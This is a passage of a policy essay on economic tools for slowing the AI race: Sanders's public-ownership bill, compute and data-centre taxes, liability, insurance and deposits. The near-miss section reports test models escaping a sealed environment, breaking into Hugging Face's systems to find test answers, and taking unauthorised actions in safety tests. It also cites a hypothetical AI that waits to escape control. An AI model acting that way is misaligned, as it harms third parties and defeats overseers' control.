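It is unclear where the fund would get the cash. Axios reads the bill as forbidding the fund to sell shares, though the text bars only payments that would require a sale. If the money had to come from dividends, each company would need to pay out 5% of its market value to all its shareholders every year. For Anthropic that would be about $88 billion, more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

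A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would also choose representatives to sit on each company's board. These representatives could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

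The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no later action, and Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Who pays for the next data centre

If the state took half of a company's shares once and then left the company alone, it would have little reason to slow down. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells new shares to fund a $100 billion project that will be worth $150 billion. The new shares dilute the state and the old owners equally, so the state bears half the cost and receives half the gain, as it would under a neutral tax. The old owners still gain, so they go ahead with the project.

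Sanders's office calls his plan a "one-time" tax, but the bill would also apply to every later issue of shares. For each share a company sold to investors, it would have to give the state another one free. The state would keep its half without paying for any of whatever the sale funds, and the existing owners would bear the whole cost.

| Value of each holding, in billions | Before the project | After it, one-off transfer | After it, Sanders bill |
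|---|---|---|---|
| Old owners | $500 | $525 | $475 |
| State | $500 | $525 | $575 |
| New investors | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Under the bill, the old owners would reject a project that creates $50 billion of value because they would lose $25 billion on it. They would accept a project paid for with new shares only if it were worth at least twice its cost, so the bill would work like a 50% tax without deductions. In the contest model, two rivals that each spend 25 would still each spend 25 after a one-off transfer, but only 12.5 under the bill.

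This means the bill would discourage spending much more than its supporters or critics seem to have noticed. It would also apply to shares given to employees, making it twice as expensive for the old owners to pay staff in shares. Anthropic depends heavily on selling shares. If the state had already owned half of it before its stock market listing, raising the same $81.3 billion would have cut the old owners' holding from 50% to about 44.6%, compared with about 47.3% under ordinary dilution.

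But companies could avoid the extra charge by borrowing or by spending their own revenue. If the company in the table borrowed the $100 billion, the debt would reduce the value of the state's shares as much as the old owners', so the project would go ahead. The bill would therefore encourage laboratories to borrow, which could make them less careful, since the owners of a heavily indebted company have less of their own money to lose in a disaster. A safer bill would set the same terms for new shares and new loans, with the state bearing none of the cost of either.

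A planned transfer could also slow companies that had not yet reached the threshold. Investors in a new laboratory would pay all its early costs and then lose half their shares once its annual sales passed $200 million. To break even, they would need to expect every $100 they put in to become worth at least $200 before the state took its half. Established companies would respond in the same way if they expected the state to take more shares later.

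But like a flat tax, a transfer of shares gives a company little reason to be more careful with a system it has already paid for. Any extra caution would have to come from how the state votes its shares.

### A public that lives on AI

Public ownership could also create pressure for faster development. The fund's payments would depend on the market value of its shares, so people would benefit as soon as investors became more hopeful about AI, even if the companies had made no profit. If a delay for safety reasons cut share prices by 20%, an annual payment of $1,000 per person would fall to $800, and a family of four would lose a total of $800 a year.

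People can care a lot about such payments. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising much larger dividends. The dividend fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, so voters are used to large changes, but they would probably punish a politician who deliberately caused a fall.

The government might also protect the companies it owned. Donald Kimball argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that ownership would give the government a reason to make sure AI companies never fail, which he calls a recipe for disaster. The bill bars the fund from bailing out an AI company, but Congress could still use other money. An expected rescue works like a partial refund of losses. If investors believed the state would cover half of the loser's costs,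 two rivals in the contest model would each spend 28.6 instead of 25.

Sanders replies that voting shares would let the public slow AI development. When he introduced the bill, he said the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said the public would be able to "say no to some of their harmful projects".

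The state would have a good economic reason to vote differently from other shareholders. The laboratory described earlier could gain $10 billion by skipping six months of tests, at an expected cost of $20 billion from accidents. If the whole $10 billion came from a rival's customers, the state would gain nothing, because it would own half of both companies. Even if all the customers were new, the state's half would be worth $5 billion, far less than the expected damage to its citizens. A government that weighed both would insist on the tests. The danger is that voters would notice the smaller payment that year but not the accident the tests had prevented.

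The bill would also give the state less power to slow a company down than it appears to. With half of the votes, the state could block a merger, but it would need at least one other shareholder to force a decision through. If its representatives held half the seats on a board, they could reject an enormous contract for chips, but they would need another director's support to order a longer safety test.

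A more serious obstacle is the bill's ban on votes that have "the effect of coordinating" competition between companies. If the commission voted for a six-month delay at both OpenAI and Anthropic, opponents would argue that this was coordination, since release dates are a large part of how the two compete. If it delayed only one, the other would take its customers. A public owner could help most by slowing all the rivals at once, and the bill may forbid that. An exception for votes on safety would fix this.

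The American Action Forum, a think tank that favors free markets, has the opposite complaint. It doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the state's representatives at every company would have the same goals. It also warns that companies would use their government directors to win contracts and keep out new competitors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would subject the technology industry to an entirely new system of regulation.

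Sanders has more support outside Congress than in it. TechRadar reported a poll in which 69% of Americans favored public ownership of half of the AI companies. Fortune (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren and the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich among his allies.

### Smaller stakes and the companies' own proposals

The Trump administration and the AI companies also support a public stake, though a much smaller one. President Trump ordered plans for an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but The Center Square reported in June 2026 that the fund did not exist yet. His administration has taken shares in more than a dozen companies, by the American Action Forum's count. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers this "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill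 proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Fortune reported that Trump's cabinet is divided on how to do this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors a fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

Sanders's summary of the bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic's proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". Neither company proposed giving up half of its shares. Sanders told NPR that Sam Altman was "not enthusiastic" about his plan.

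OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported in July. Tom's Hardware valued the stake at $42.6 billion, but it would be worth $62.5 billion at OpenAI's November valuation. The other leading laboratories would be expected to give the same share, but none had agreed, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

A 5% stake would do almost nothing to slow a race, because the state would have too few votes to slow the companies down and the other owners would keep 95% of the reward. It could even be worse than no stake, because it might help the companies go faster. Ethan Zuckerman suggests in Prospect that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the state as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Universal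 Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* tells investors that a partly state-owned AI company would be "harder to tax punitively". Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also raises the conflict of interest for a government that regulates a company it partly owns.

Supporters often point to Norway's fund as a model, but the blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are too different from the oil industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. One important difference is that Norway spreads its oil money across thousands of foreign companies, whereas an AI fund would hold shares in one domestic industry. Selling those shares and buying a similar spread of investments would make citizens less dependent on an AI boom, and so more willing to let the government slow AI companies down, but the government would lose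 the shareholder votes it could use to do so.

### When rivals own part of each other

The companies could also exchange shares with each other, so that each would lose less if another won. Suppose two companies each own a third of the other, and one wins a prize of 100 while the other earns nothing. The loser's third of the winner is worth more than 33, because the winner also owns part of the loser and so gets some of the prize back. Once these circular claims are settled, the winner's outside shareholders have 75 and the loser's have 25, which reduces the gap between winning and losing from 100 to 50.

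The table applies this to the three models of a race. The last column assumes that the companies fund their spending by issuing new shares, and that each gives its rival enough extra shares to keep the rival's stake at one third. Sanders's bill would protect the state's stake from dilution in the same way.

| Two rivals | No shares in each other | Each owns a third of the other | Each owns a third, with no dilution |
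|---|---|---|---|
| Contest: spending per company | 25 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Safety: risk of disaster | 22.9% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Deployment: prize at which rivals deploy | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

Exchanging ordinary shares makes the companies safer because it lowers effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.29. The exchange reduces spending less than a direct payment of 25 to the loser would, because each company also bears part of its rival's costs. In the deployment model, this cost sharing cancels the benefit, so the rivals deploy as early as they would without the exchange. Protecting the shares against dilution solves the problem because each company then pays its own racing costs.

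Even ordinary shares would make a truce easier, though. In the earlier example with a prize of 30, a developer was better off waiting only if it thought its rival was less than 30% likely to deploy. If each developer owned a third of the other, that limit would rise to 58%.

Some AI companies already own part of a competitor. Google develops its own models and has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft is OpenAI's most important backer, as City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* describes. Google's stake weakens its incentive to race because it loses less if Anthropic wins, but Anthropic has no matching stake in Google. Google's investment has also given Anthropic more money to race with, so overall it may well have sped up the race.

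Competition law is the main obstacle to a larger exchange. A company that owns a third of its rival has less reason to cut prices, because it bears a third of any profit the rival loses. In a 2018 study, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that fares were 3% to 7% higher on the average American air route because the airlines had many of the same large shareholders. Other economists dispute the result.

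Owning shares in competing companies is legal under federal law unless it may substantially reduce competition. Ordinary index funds do it all the time, but two leading laboratories that swapped a third of their shares would very likely break this rule. The American Action Forum overstates the law when it calls common ownership of competitors generally illegal. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which it cites, stops the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors.

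They might have a better chance if they exchanged warrants that became valuable only if the other company was worth more than, say, $10 trillion. At today's valuations, each company would still keep the full benefit of taking a customer from the other, so they would have almost as much reason to compete on price. The warrants would matter only if one company came close to winning outright, which is when a rival has the most reason to release an unsafe system.

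## Taxes on computing power, AI output and data centres

A tax on compute makes the race more expensive, while a windfall tax or a public shareholding reduces what a company gains by winning it. Companies owe the compute tax as soon as they buy or use compute, even if they never make a profit, so the government doesn't have to define AI profits or convince anyone that a tax will last until the 2030s.

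### Taxing the effort instead of the reward

Suppose the two rivals in the contest model face a 100% tax on compute, so each dollar of compute costs two dollars. With a prize of 100, each rival still spends 25, but half goes to the state, so each buys only 12.5 worth of compute. The table compares this with a 50% tax on the prize. Its last column assumes that winning also brings power or prestige worth another 100.

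| Two rivals, prize of 100 | Compute each buys | State collects | Each company expects to gain | Compute each buys if winning also brings power worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 50% tax on the prize, no deductions | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100% tax on compute | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The compute tax halves the companies' racing effort without making either company worse off. In principle, companies should therefore resist it less than a tax on the prize, but it does not discourage newcomers from joining the race.

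The last column shows the compute tax's main advantage. A founder who wants a place in history needs as many chips as one who wants money, so the tax halves the compute each buys. The tax on the prize cuts compute purchases by only a quarter when half of the reward isn't money.

A compute tax can also delay the release of an unsafe system, but only if the developer still has compute to pay for. In Tan's example, a 100% tax on the whole remaining cost would double the prize at which rivals deploy, from 12.5 to 25. The tax would have no effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where companies gain speed by skipping precautions rather than by spending money.

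A tax that doubled the price of compute overnight would be hard to impose. Anthropic can't cancel about $440 billion of its infrastructure contracts, so the tax could add roughly another $440 billion to its bills without changing what it had already agreed to buy. A government would probably have to raise the rate in steps. If it taxed chip purchases, companies would buy early to avoid the higher rates, so it should tax chip use instead.

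### What American politicians have proposed

The leading American proposals of 2026 have much lower rates, and their sponsors mostly want revenue.

| Sponsor | Tax base | Rate | Main stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Ron Wyden | Revenue of data centres in the United States | A "low single-digit" percentage | Helping workers and communities |
| Senator Mark Warner | No new tax, but AI data centres lose a tax break | – | Cleaner data centres in one bill, retraining workers in another |
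| Senator Elizabeth Warren | Electricity used by data centres | Not stated | Health care, education and jobs |
| Representative Greg Casar | Tokens or AI revenue, whichever produces the larger tax | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Slowing job losses and paying for public jobs |

Wyden's plan, set out in an August white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would tax data centre operators on their gross receipts, meaning revenue before costs. A company that trains its own models in its own data centre has no such revenue, so for the largest operators and customers the staff propose a minimum based on the cost of running the centre plus a profit margin.

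This rule makes the plan partly a compute tax. Suppose a laboratory's data centre costs $5 billion a year to run, including a share of the cost of its equipment, and the government adds a margin of 20% to that figure. At a rate of 3%, the laboratory would owe $180 million, which would add 3.6% to the cost of its compute even if it sold nothing.

In her TIME article *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), Warren says that larger data centres should pay more and that the tax would let America "stay competitive in the AI race". A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would impose a similar tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and raise $1.76 billion a year, Thomson Reuters reports.

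A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centres use would hardly affect the race, because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would owe about $88 million, but it costs roughly $50 billion to build, or $10 billion a year if its equipment lasts five years. To double that annual cost, the tax would have to be more than $1 per kilowatt-hour. Companies could also reduce what they owe by buying chips that do more work with the same electricity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* counts such savings as a benefit. They would benefit a data centre's neighbours, but they would also make the tax less effective at slowing AI development.

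Casar's bill is the only one of the four plans meant to change how much people use AI. He wrote in The American Prospect that he wants the tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". Osmonbekov reports that the starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less. The bill's unemployment measure also counts people who have given up looking for work, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Casar told DealBook, in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, that taxing the higher of two amounts stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

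A 3% tax on revenue would have cost Anthropic about $510 million for the third quarter of 2026. If it had not raised its prices, its operating loss would have grown from $0.6 billion to about $1.1 billion. A tax on profits would have collected nothing from it. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, while saying it was not in his economic interest.

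Because the rate depends on unemployment, the tax would stay low during a dangerous race that had not yet put many people out of work. It would also rise in a recession that AI did not cause.

### Ending a tax break for speed

American companies can already deduct the full cost of data centre equipment in the year they start using it. Accountants call this full expensing, or 100% bonus depreciation. Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of chips and servers and pays the 21% federal tax rate. Full expensing cuts its tax by $2.1 billion in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year.

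The total saving is the same, but at 8% interest the five smaller savings are worth $1.81 billion at the time of purchase. Full expensing is therefore worth about $290 million more, or 3% of the price of the equipment.

The effect on one year's tax bill can be much larger when a company's equipment purchases grow every year. Microsoft's current tax bill fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year while its income rose sharply, according to *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026). Total American corporate tax payments were down by 25%, or $96 billion, after falling by 15% the year before. Ramzanali cites federal tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft, 3.6% for Meta and 7.9% for Alphabet.

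Full expensing explains only part of this. Faler also mentions tariff refunds, the end of a one-time charge on old foreign profits, and a looser minimum tax, which Meta said had saved it billions of dollars. The government will recover some of the lost revenue in later years, when the companies have used up their deductions.

Senator Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July. It would end full expensing for any data centre that has at least one graphics processor and devotes at least 20% of its use to AI. But a building with a high environmental rating (LEED Gold or Platinum) would keep the tax break. The break is worth about $290 million on every $10 billion of equipment, so many companies would probably get the rating and build just as fast.

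His *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* has no such exception. It would withdraw the tax break for five years and spend the money on retraining workers. It describes this as an alternative to "taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". Both bills cover equipment that a company starts using after the law passes. Unless Congress backdated the change, companies would have a reason to rush to put equipment into use while it debated the bills.

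Wyden would also end full expensing for new data centres and two tax breaks for property investors. A laboratory without profits has no tax to save, so it would lose nothing directly, but it would probably pay more to rent compute from profitable companies.

In the contest model, two profitable rivals that lost full expensing would each buy 24.1 units of compute instead of 25, if all their compute costs were for equipment. Adding Wyden's revenue tax, at 3.6% of cost, would lower this to 23.3, a total cut of about 7%. Wyden's staff say that American data centre construction has quadrupled in four years, a pace that would make up a 7% cut in less than three months.

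Supporters of ending the tax break expect even less effect. Wyden's staff call the break "unnecessary" because companies would build the data centres anyway. Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy told Faler the idea that companies are building because of the tax laws "doesn't pass the laugh test". This is a strong argument for ending the tax break to raise revenue, but if they are right, ending it would not slow the race. It would still be a sensible first step for a government that wants to slow AI, because such a government has no reason to help pay for the chips.

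### Who would bear the cost

Opponents say a tax on revenue can take more than a company's profit. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, Michel considers a $1 billion data centre with revenue of $220 million a year and a profit before tax of 15%, or $33 million. A 3% tax on its revenue would be $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. Other taxes already take from 24% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California, so the total in Santa Clara would reach 100%. If the profit margin were 10%, the total would exceed 100% in four of the 12 places he compares.

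Michel concludes that the tax could end new data centre development. His figures assume that the operator can't raise its prices, but a 3.1% increase would restore its profit. Operators could probably pass most of the tax on to customers while laboratories are competing for capacity. Compute would then become slightly more expensive, and fewer data centres would be built only if customers bought less of it.

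Laboratories would pass some of the tax on to their customers, including hospitals and small businesses that use AI for harmless purposes. Chip makers might bear part of it too. If they already sell every chip they can make, a tax on compute could lower the price they receive without reducing the number of chips in use. It would then raise money but not slow anyone down until supply caught up with demand.

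Michel also objects that a tax on revenue favors the most profitable companies. A 3% tax takes 30% of profit from an operator with a 10% margin, but only 7.5% from one with a 40% margin. Wyden's staff would exempt small local operators, unless they sold to the largest technology companies.

The contest model suggests that a uniform compute tax would not improve a rich company's chance of winning. Suppose one of the two rivals can raise only 10 and has a 32% chance of winning without a tax. A 100% tax halves the compute each rival buys, so the poorer rival's chance stays at 32%.

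A tax on new chips alone would be much less fair. If an established company already has 25 units of compute and a newcomer has none, the newcomer would buy 25 units without a tax and have an even chance of winning. With a 100% tax on new chips, it would buy 10.4 units, and its chance would fall to 29%. Wyden's staff would exempt equipment from before 2024 but deny the exemption to the largest companies, which avoids the worst of this problem.

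Wyden's staff have not yet decided how to treat data centres that companies build abroad to avoid the tax.

### Which computing to tax

A tax on everyday AI use suits a government worried about jobs, because workers lose their jobs when companies use AI. The race to build more capable systems depends more on the compute laboratories use for training and research.

Irwin and colleagues favor a token tax because it would interfere little with the race. They would charge it only on final sales to consumers, so a company using a chatbot in its business would not pay. In a comparison of seven taxes, they rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computing operations. These ratings are their own judgment, but if the ratings are right, a government trying to slow AI development should choose the tax on operations.

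A token tax could even speed up research. The laboratories in Gan's model divide their compute between serving customers and making AI more capable. If a tax makes serving customers less profitable, the laboratories have a reason to move compute into research, unless they expect the tax to take as large a share of their earnings from winning the race. Casar's bill might avoid this if it taxes tokens laboratories process for their own research. PolicyRisk's summary mentions tokens "processed", but *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) mentions only tokens that companies sell.

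A tax on training alone would miss some of the computing that drives the race, because developers also use finished models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, which technically counts as everyday use. A better tax base would be all the compute a developer uses for its own work, with an exemption for compute that serves outside customers. The exemption would also spare customers such as hospitals and small businesses.

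Irwin and colleagues point out that the largest cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it is used to train or run a model. They suggest making these companies check what AI developers report. This would work less well for Google, which owns its data centres and would be checking itself.

The government could also exempt small users. If it exempted each user's first $1 billion of research compute a year and taxed the rest at 50%, a university would owe nothing, and a laboratory that used $20 billion would owe $9.5 billion. The exemption would not weaken a large laboratory's incentive to use less compute, because each additional chip would still cost 50% more to use. A tax that covered a whole training run once it passed a certain size would work less well, because developers would stop just below the limit or split one run into several.

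### When expensive compute makes AI less safe

Laboratories also need compute for safety research and testing, so a tax on all their compute could make AI more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, using a model in which companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If a disaster happens, no company gets the prize and there is additional damage.

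If companies are identical, a higher price for compute makes them buy less of it for both safety and capabilities work. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but less capable systems may also be easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price improves safety only if the second effect outweighs the first.

Suppose a laboratory has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, and that its performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. A tax makes the laboratory halve the compute it spends on each, so its performance falls by 29%. If each 1% of extra performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 2%, the tax raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 85%. If each 1% lowers the odds by only 0.5%, the tax reduces that chance to 77%. At 1%, the tax makes no difference.

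Nobody knows the real figure. Jensen and colleagues think a significant conflict between performance and safety is more likely than a small one, but this doesn't establish that the conflict is strong enough for a tax to help. The figure may also change as AI systems become more capable and harder to test.

In the model, taxing only the compute used for performance would lead laboratories to build less capable systems without making safety work more expensive. But to avoid the tax, laboratories would label as much of their research as possible as safety research. A narrower exemption for tests by independent evaluators, who are not trying to build better systems, would be harder to abuse.

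A government might instead subsidise compute for the most careful company. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single company can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be safe. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely if the company is only slightly more careful than its rivals, because they may become less careful to keep up. This is a reason to be cautious about tax discounts for companies with good safety records.

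Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically and tested their claims on selected values, so they have not proved the claims mathematically. Companies in the model also can't enter or leave the race, although a high compute tax might well drive some out.

### Slowing the use of a risky technology

Heavy taxes on everyday use may also be justified, at least in some industries. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may prove disastrous. If a disaster happens, some industries can't go back to the old technology. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely.

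In their main example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology then can't give it up. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower that 20% chance to about 8%.

They find that the economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the technology if it raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower for a more powerful technology because the damage grows with its power, while the long-run benefits of fast growth are so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

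Companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. If a disaster in an industry would do harm worth four times the industry's output each year, and half of that harm would fall on the companies themselves, the equations for the slower-growth case imply that companies would start using the technology after about 29 years. Society would do better if they waited 40. The right tax on its use would be about 20% of the industry's output in year 29 and would fall to 12% by year 40, as a disaster came to look less likely.

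This is far more than the 3% in Casar's bill, but many other industries would owe much less. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single rate for all industries generally can't produce the best result. If spreading disinformation is very profitable for a social media company and harms mainly other people, a uniform tax might stop a useful medical service before it stopped the disinformation. When the government can't set a separate rate for each industry, they suggest temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous industries and letting the others decide whether to use it.

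These results depend on rough guesses about the risk, and on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mostly from using it, some early use in low-risk industries would be worth allowing.

Delaying the technology's use would also make winning a race to develop it less valuable, though Acemoglu and Lensman do not model such a race. If a laboratory had to wait 11 more years to sell to an industry, those sales would be worth less than half as much today at 8% interest. If investors expected a tax on use in the most dangerous industries, it could therefore discourage spending on the race now.

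## Charging for risk: liability, insurance and deposits

A compute tax is only a rough charge for risk, because careful and careless laboratories pay the same tax on each chip. A Pigouvian tax would instead match each developer's expected harm, which is the damage from a disaster multiplied by the chance that the developer causes one.

In a hypothetical example, two developers each make $100 billion in profit and are worth $500 billion, and a disaster would cause $10 trillion in harm.

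| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing a disaster | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 50% windfall tax | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Charge equal to expected harm | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected cost of ordinary lawsuits | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |

Becoming careful would save the careless developer $90 billion under the charge for expected harm and nothing under the windfall tax. But to set the charge, the government would need to know the chance of a disaster, which is even harder to measure than AI profits. If experts' estimates ran from 0.01% to 1%, the charge could be anything from $1 billion to $100 billion.

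### Why ordinary lawsuits charge too little

Lawsuits charge for harm after it happens, so nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability directly addresses the central problem of advanced AI, the risk that developers impose on other people. He is responding to critics who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over.

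Lawsuits work badly for the largest harms because a company can lose no more than it owns. The careless developer in the table has a 1% chance of losing $500 billion, so it faces only $5 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm. Limited liability means its shareholders don't have to pay the rest. Becoming careful would cut the developer's expected loss by $4.5 billion. If the necessary safety work cost $20 billion, the developer would skip it, even though it would prevent $90 billion of expected harm. After the worst catastrophes, there might also be no court left to hear a claim.

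Liability also misses some of the harm from racing. In a post for LawAI, a research institute, Weil notes that one laboratory's advance could lead its rivals to move faster and take less care. He thinks holding the first laboratory responsible for what the others then did would be neither appropriate nor feasible. A tax on the prize could reduce the pressure to race.

### Punitive damages for near misses

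In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says they were looking for the answers to the test. They touched no customer data, so ordinary damages would probably cover little more than the clean-up. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute to strengthen the community's defences, but OpenAI had not agreed.

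In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using such near misses to charge developers for risking catastrophes that courts could never compensate. A court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's actual loss, to reflect the larger disaster the developer risked.

Suppose the careless developer also has a 25% chance of causing a near miss. Ordinary liability leaves $95 billion of its expected harm uncharged. To cover that, the court would have to add $380 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, because a 25% chance of paying $380 billion has an expected cost of $95 billion. If the chance were only 10%, the award would have to be $950 billion, nearly twice what the developer is worth. Below 19%, the required award is more than the developer could pay, so it would not face the full charge.

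Near misses may well be common enough. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs described by the UK AI Security Institute. But the most dangerous systems might give no warning. Weil describes an AI that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control, in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. He accepts that liability handles such cases poorly.

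Punitive damages could also lead developers to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would therefore base the award largely on how much preventing that kind of near miss also reduces the risk of a catastrophe, with the highest awards where it reduces that risk most.

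American courts might reject the idea. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that it would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $380 billion would be 38,000 times the actual loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. The paper also says developers might not be able to tell clearly enough from such awards which precautions to take.

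### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that set its prices accurately would charge a careless developer more even before an accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to insure against events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, even if nobody could prove it was at fault.

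Nuclear power is the model for this. Each American reactor operator buys $500 million of private cover, and after a larger accident all the operators would share the cost, up to about $16 billion in total. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model. CSIS objects that there are only about a hundred reactors, all under one regulator, and that an accident at one of them is a single local event. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

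Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and advise them on safety. Another LawAI post explains that insurers profit when their customers have fewer accidents, which is why car insurers pay for safety training and track how people drive. An insurer's price would also provide an outside estimate of risk to a developer that underestimated its own, or believed that only its rivals were dangerous.

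Cyber insurance gives less reason for optimism. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks. Insurance without supervision gives a company less reason to be careful.

Insurers also could not pay for the largest disasters. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore suggests that governments cover the rest for a fee based on each developer's risk. The fee would work like a Pigouvian tax; without it, the government's guarantee would work like a loss refund. But the government would have no financial reason to set the right fee for the risk of human extinction, since it would never have to pay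 the claim.

Developers could instead insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the leading AI companies. The insurer would enforce safety standards and let members review each other's accidents. Members would have good reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for the others' mistakes. Kvist and Dattani co-founded a company that sells AI insurance.

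But sharing the cost equally would not slow a race to deploy. If two members paid the same amount for a disaster whichever of them had caused it, the cost would cancel out, just as the disaster itself does in Tan's model. The charge would slow the race only if the member that caused the disaster paid more than the other.

### A deposit before release

Tan argues that a penalty for causing human extinction would be useless because nobody would be alive to pay it. Tan instead proposes that developers deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before releasing an advanced system. A developer would lose the deposit if it released the system without a safety certificate from an independent body, whether or not a disaster followed.

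In Tan's model, where a disaster costs each of two rivals D, the penalty on the deployer must be 2D to delay deployment until it benefits the two rivals together. An ordinary Pigouvian charge would be only D, the harm to the rival, because it assumes the deployer already takes its own loss into account. In this race, the deployer disregards its own loss because it expects to suffer the same loss if its rival deploys first, so the penalty has to cover both losses.

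The table uses the earlier example, in which deployment costs 10, has an 80% chance of being safe, and benefits the two sides together once the prize reaches 62.5. D is 100.

| Penalty if the system causes a disaster | Prize at which rivals deploy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| 40 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 (twice D) | 62.5 |

A smaller penalty still helps because only the company that deploys pays it, so every dollar makes deploying first less attractive. But Tan counts only the harm to the two rivals. If the disaster also cost the rest of the world 300, the penalty would have to be 500.

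Tan admits that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers the rule most useful for disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A deposit might still make extinction less likely. Developers can't tell in advance how much damage an unsafe system will do, so a penalty that discourages them from releasing one reduces the risk of extinction as well as of survivable disasters.

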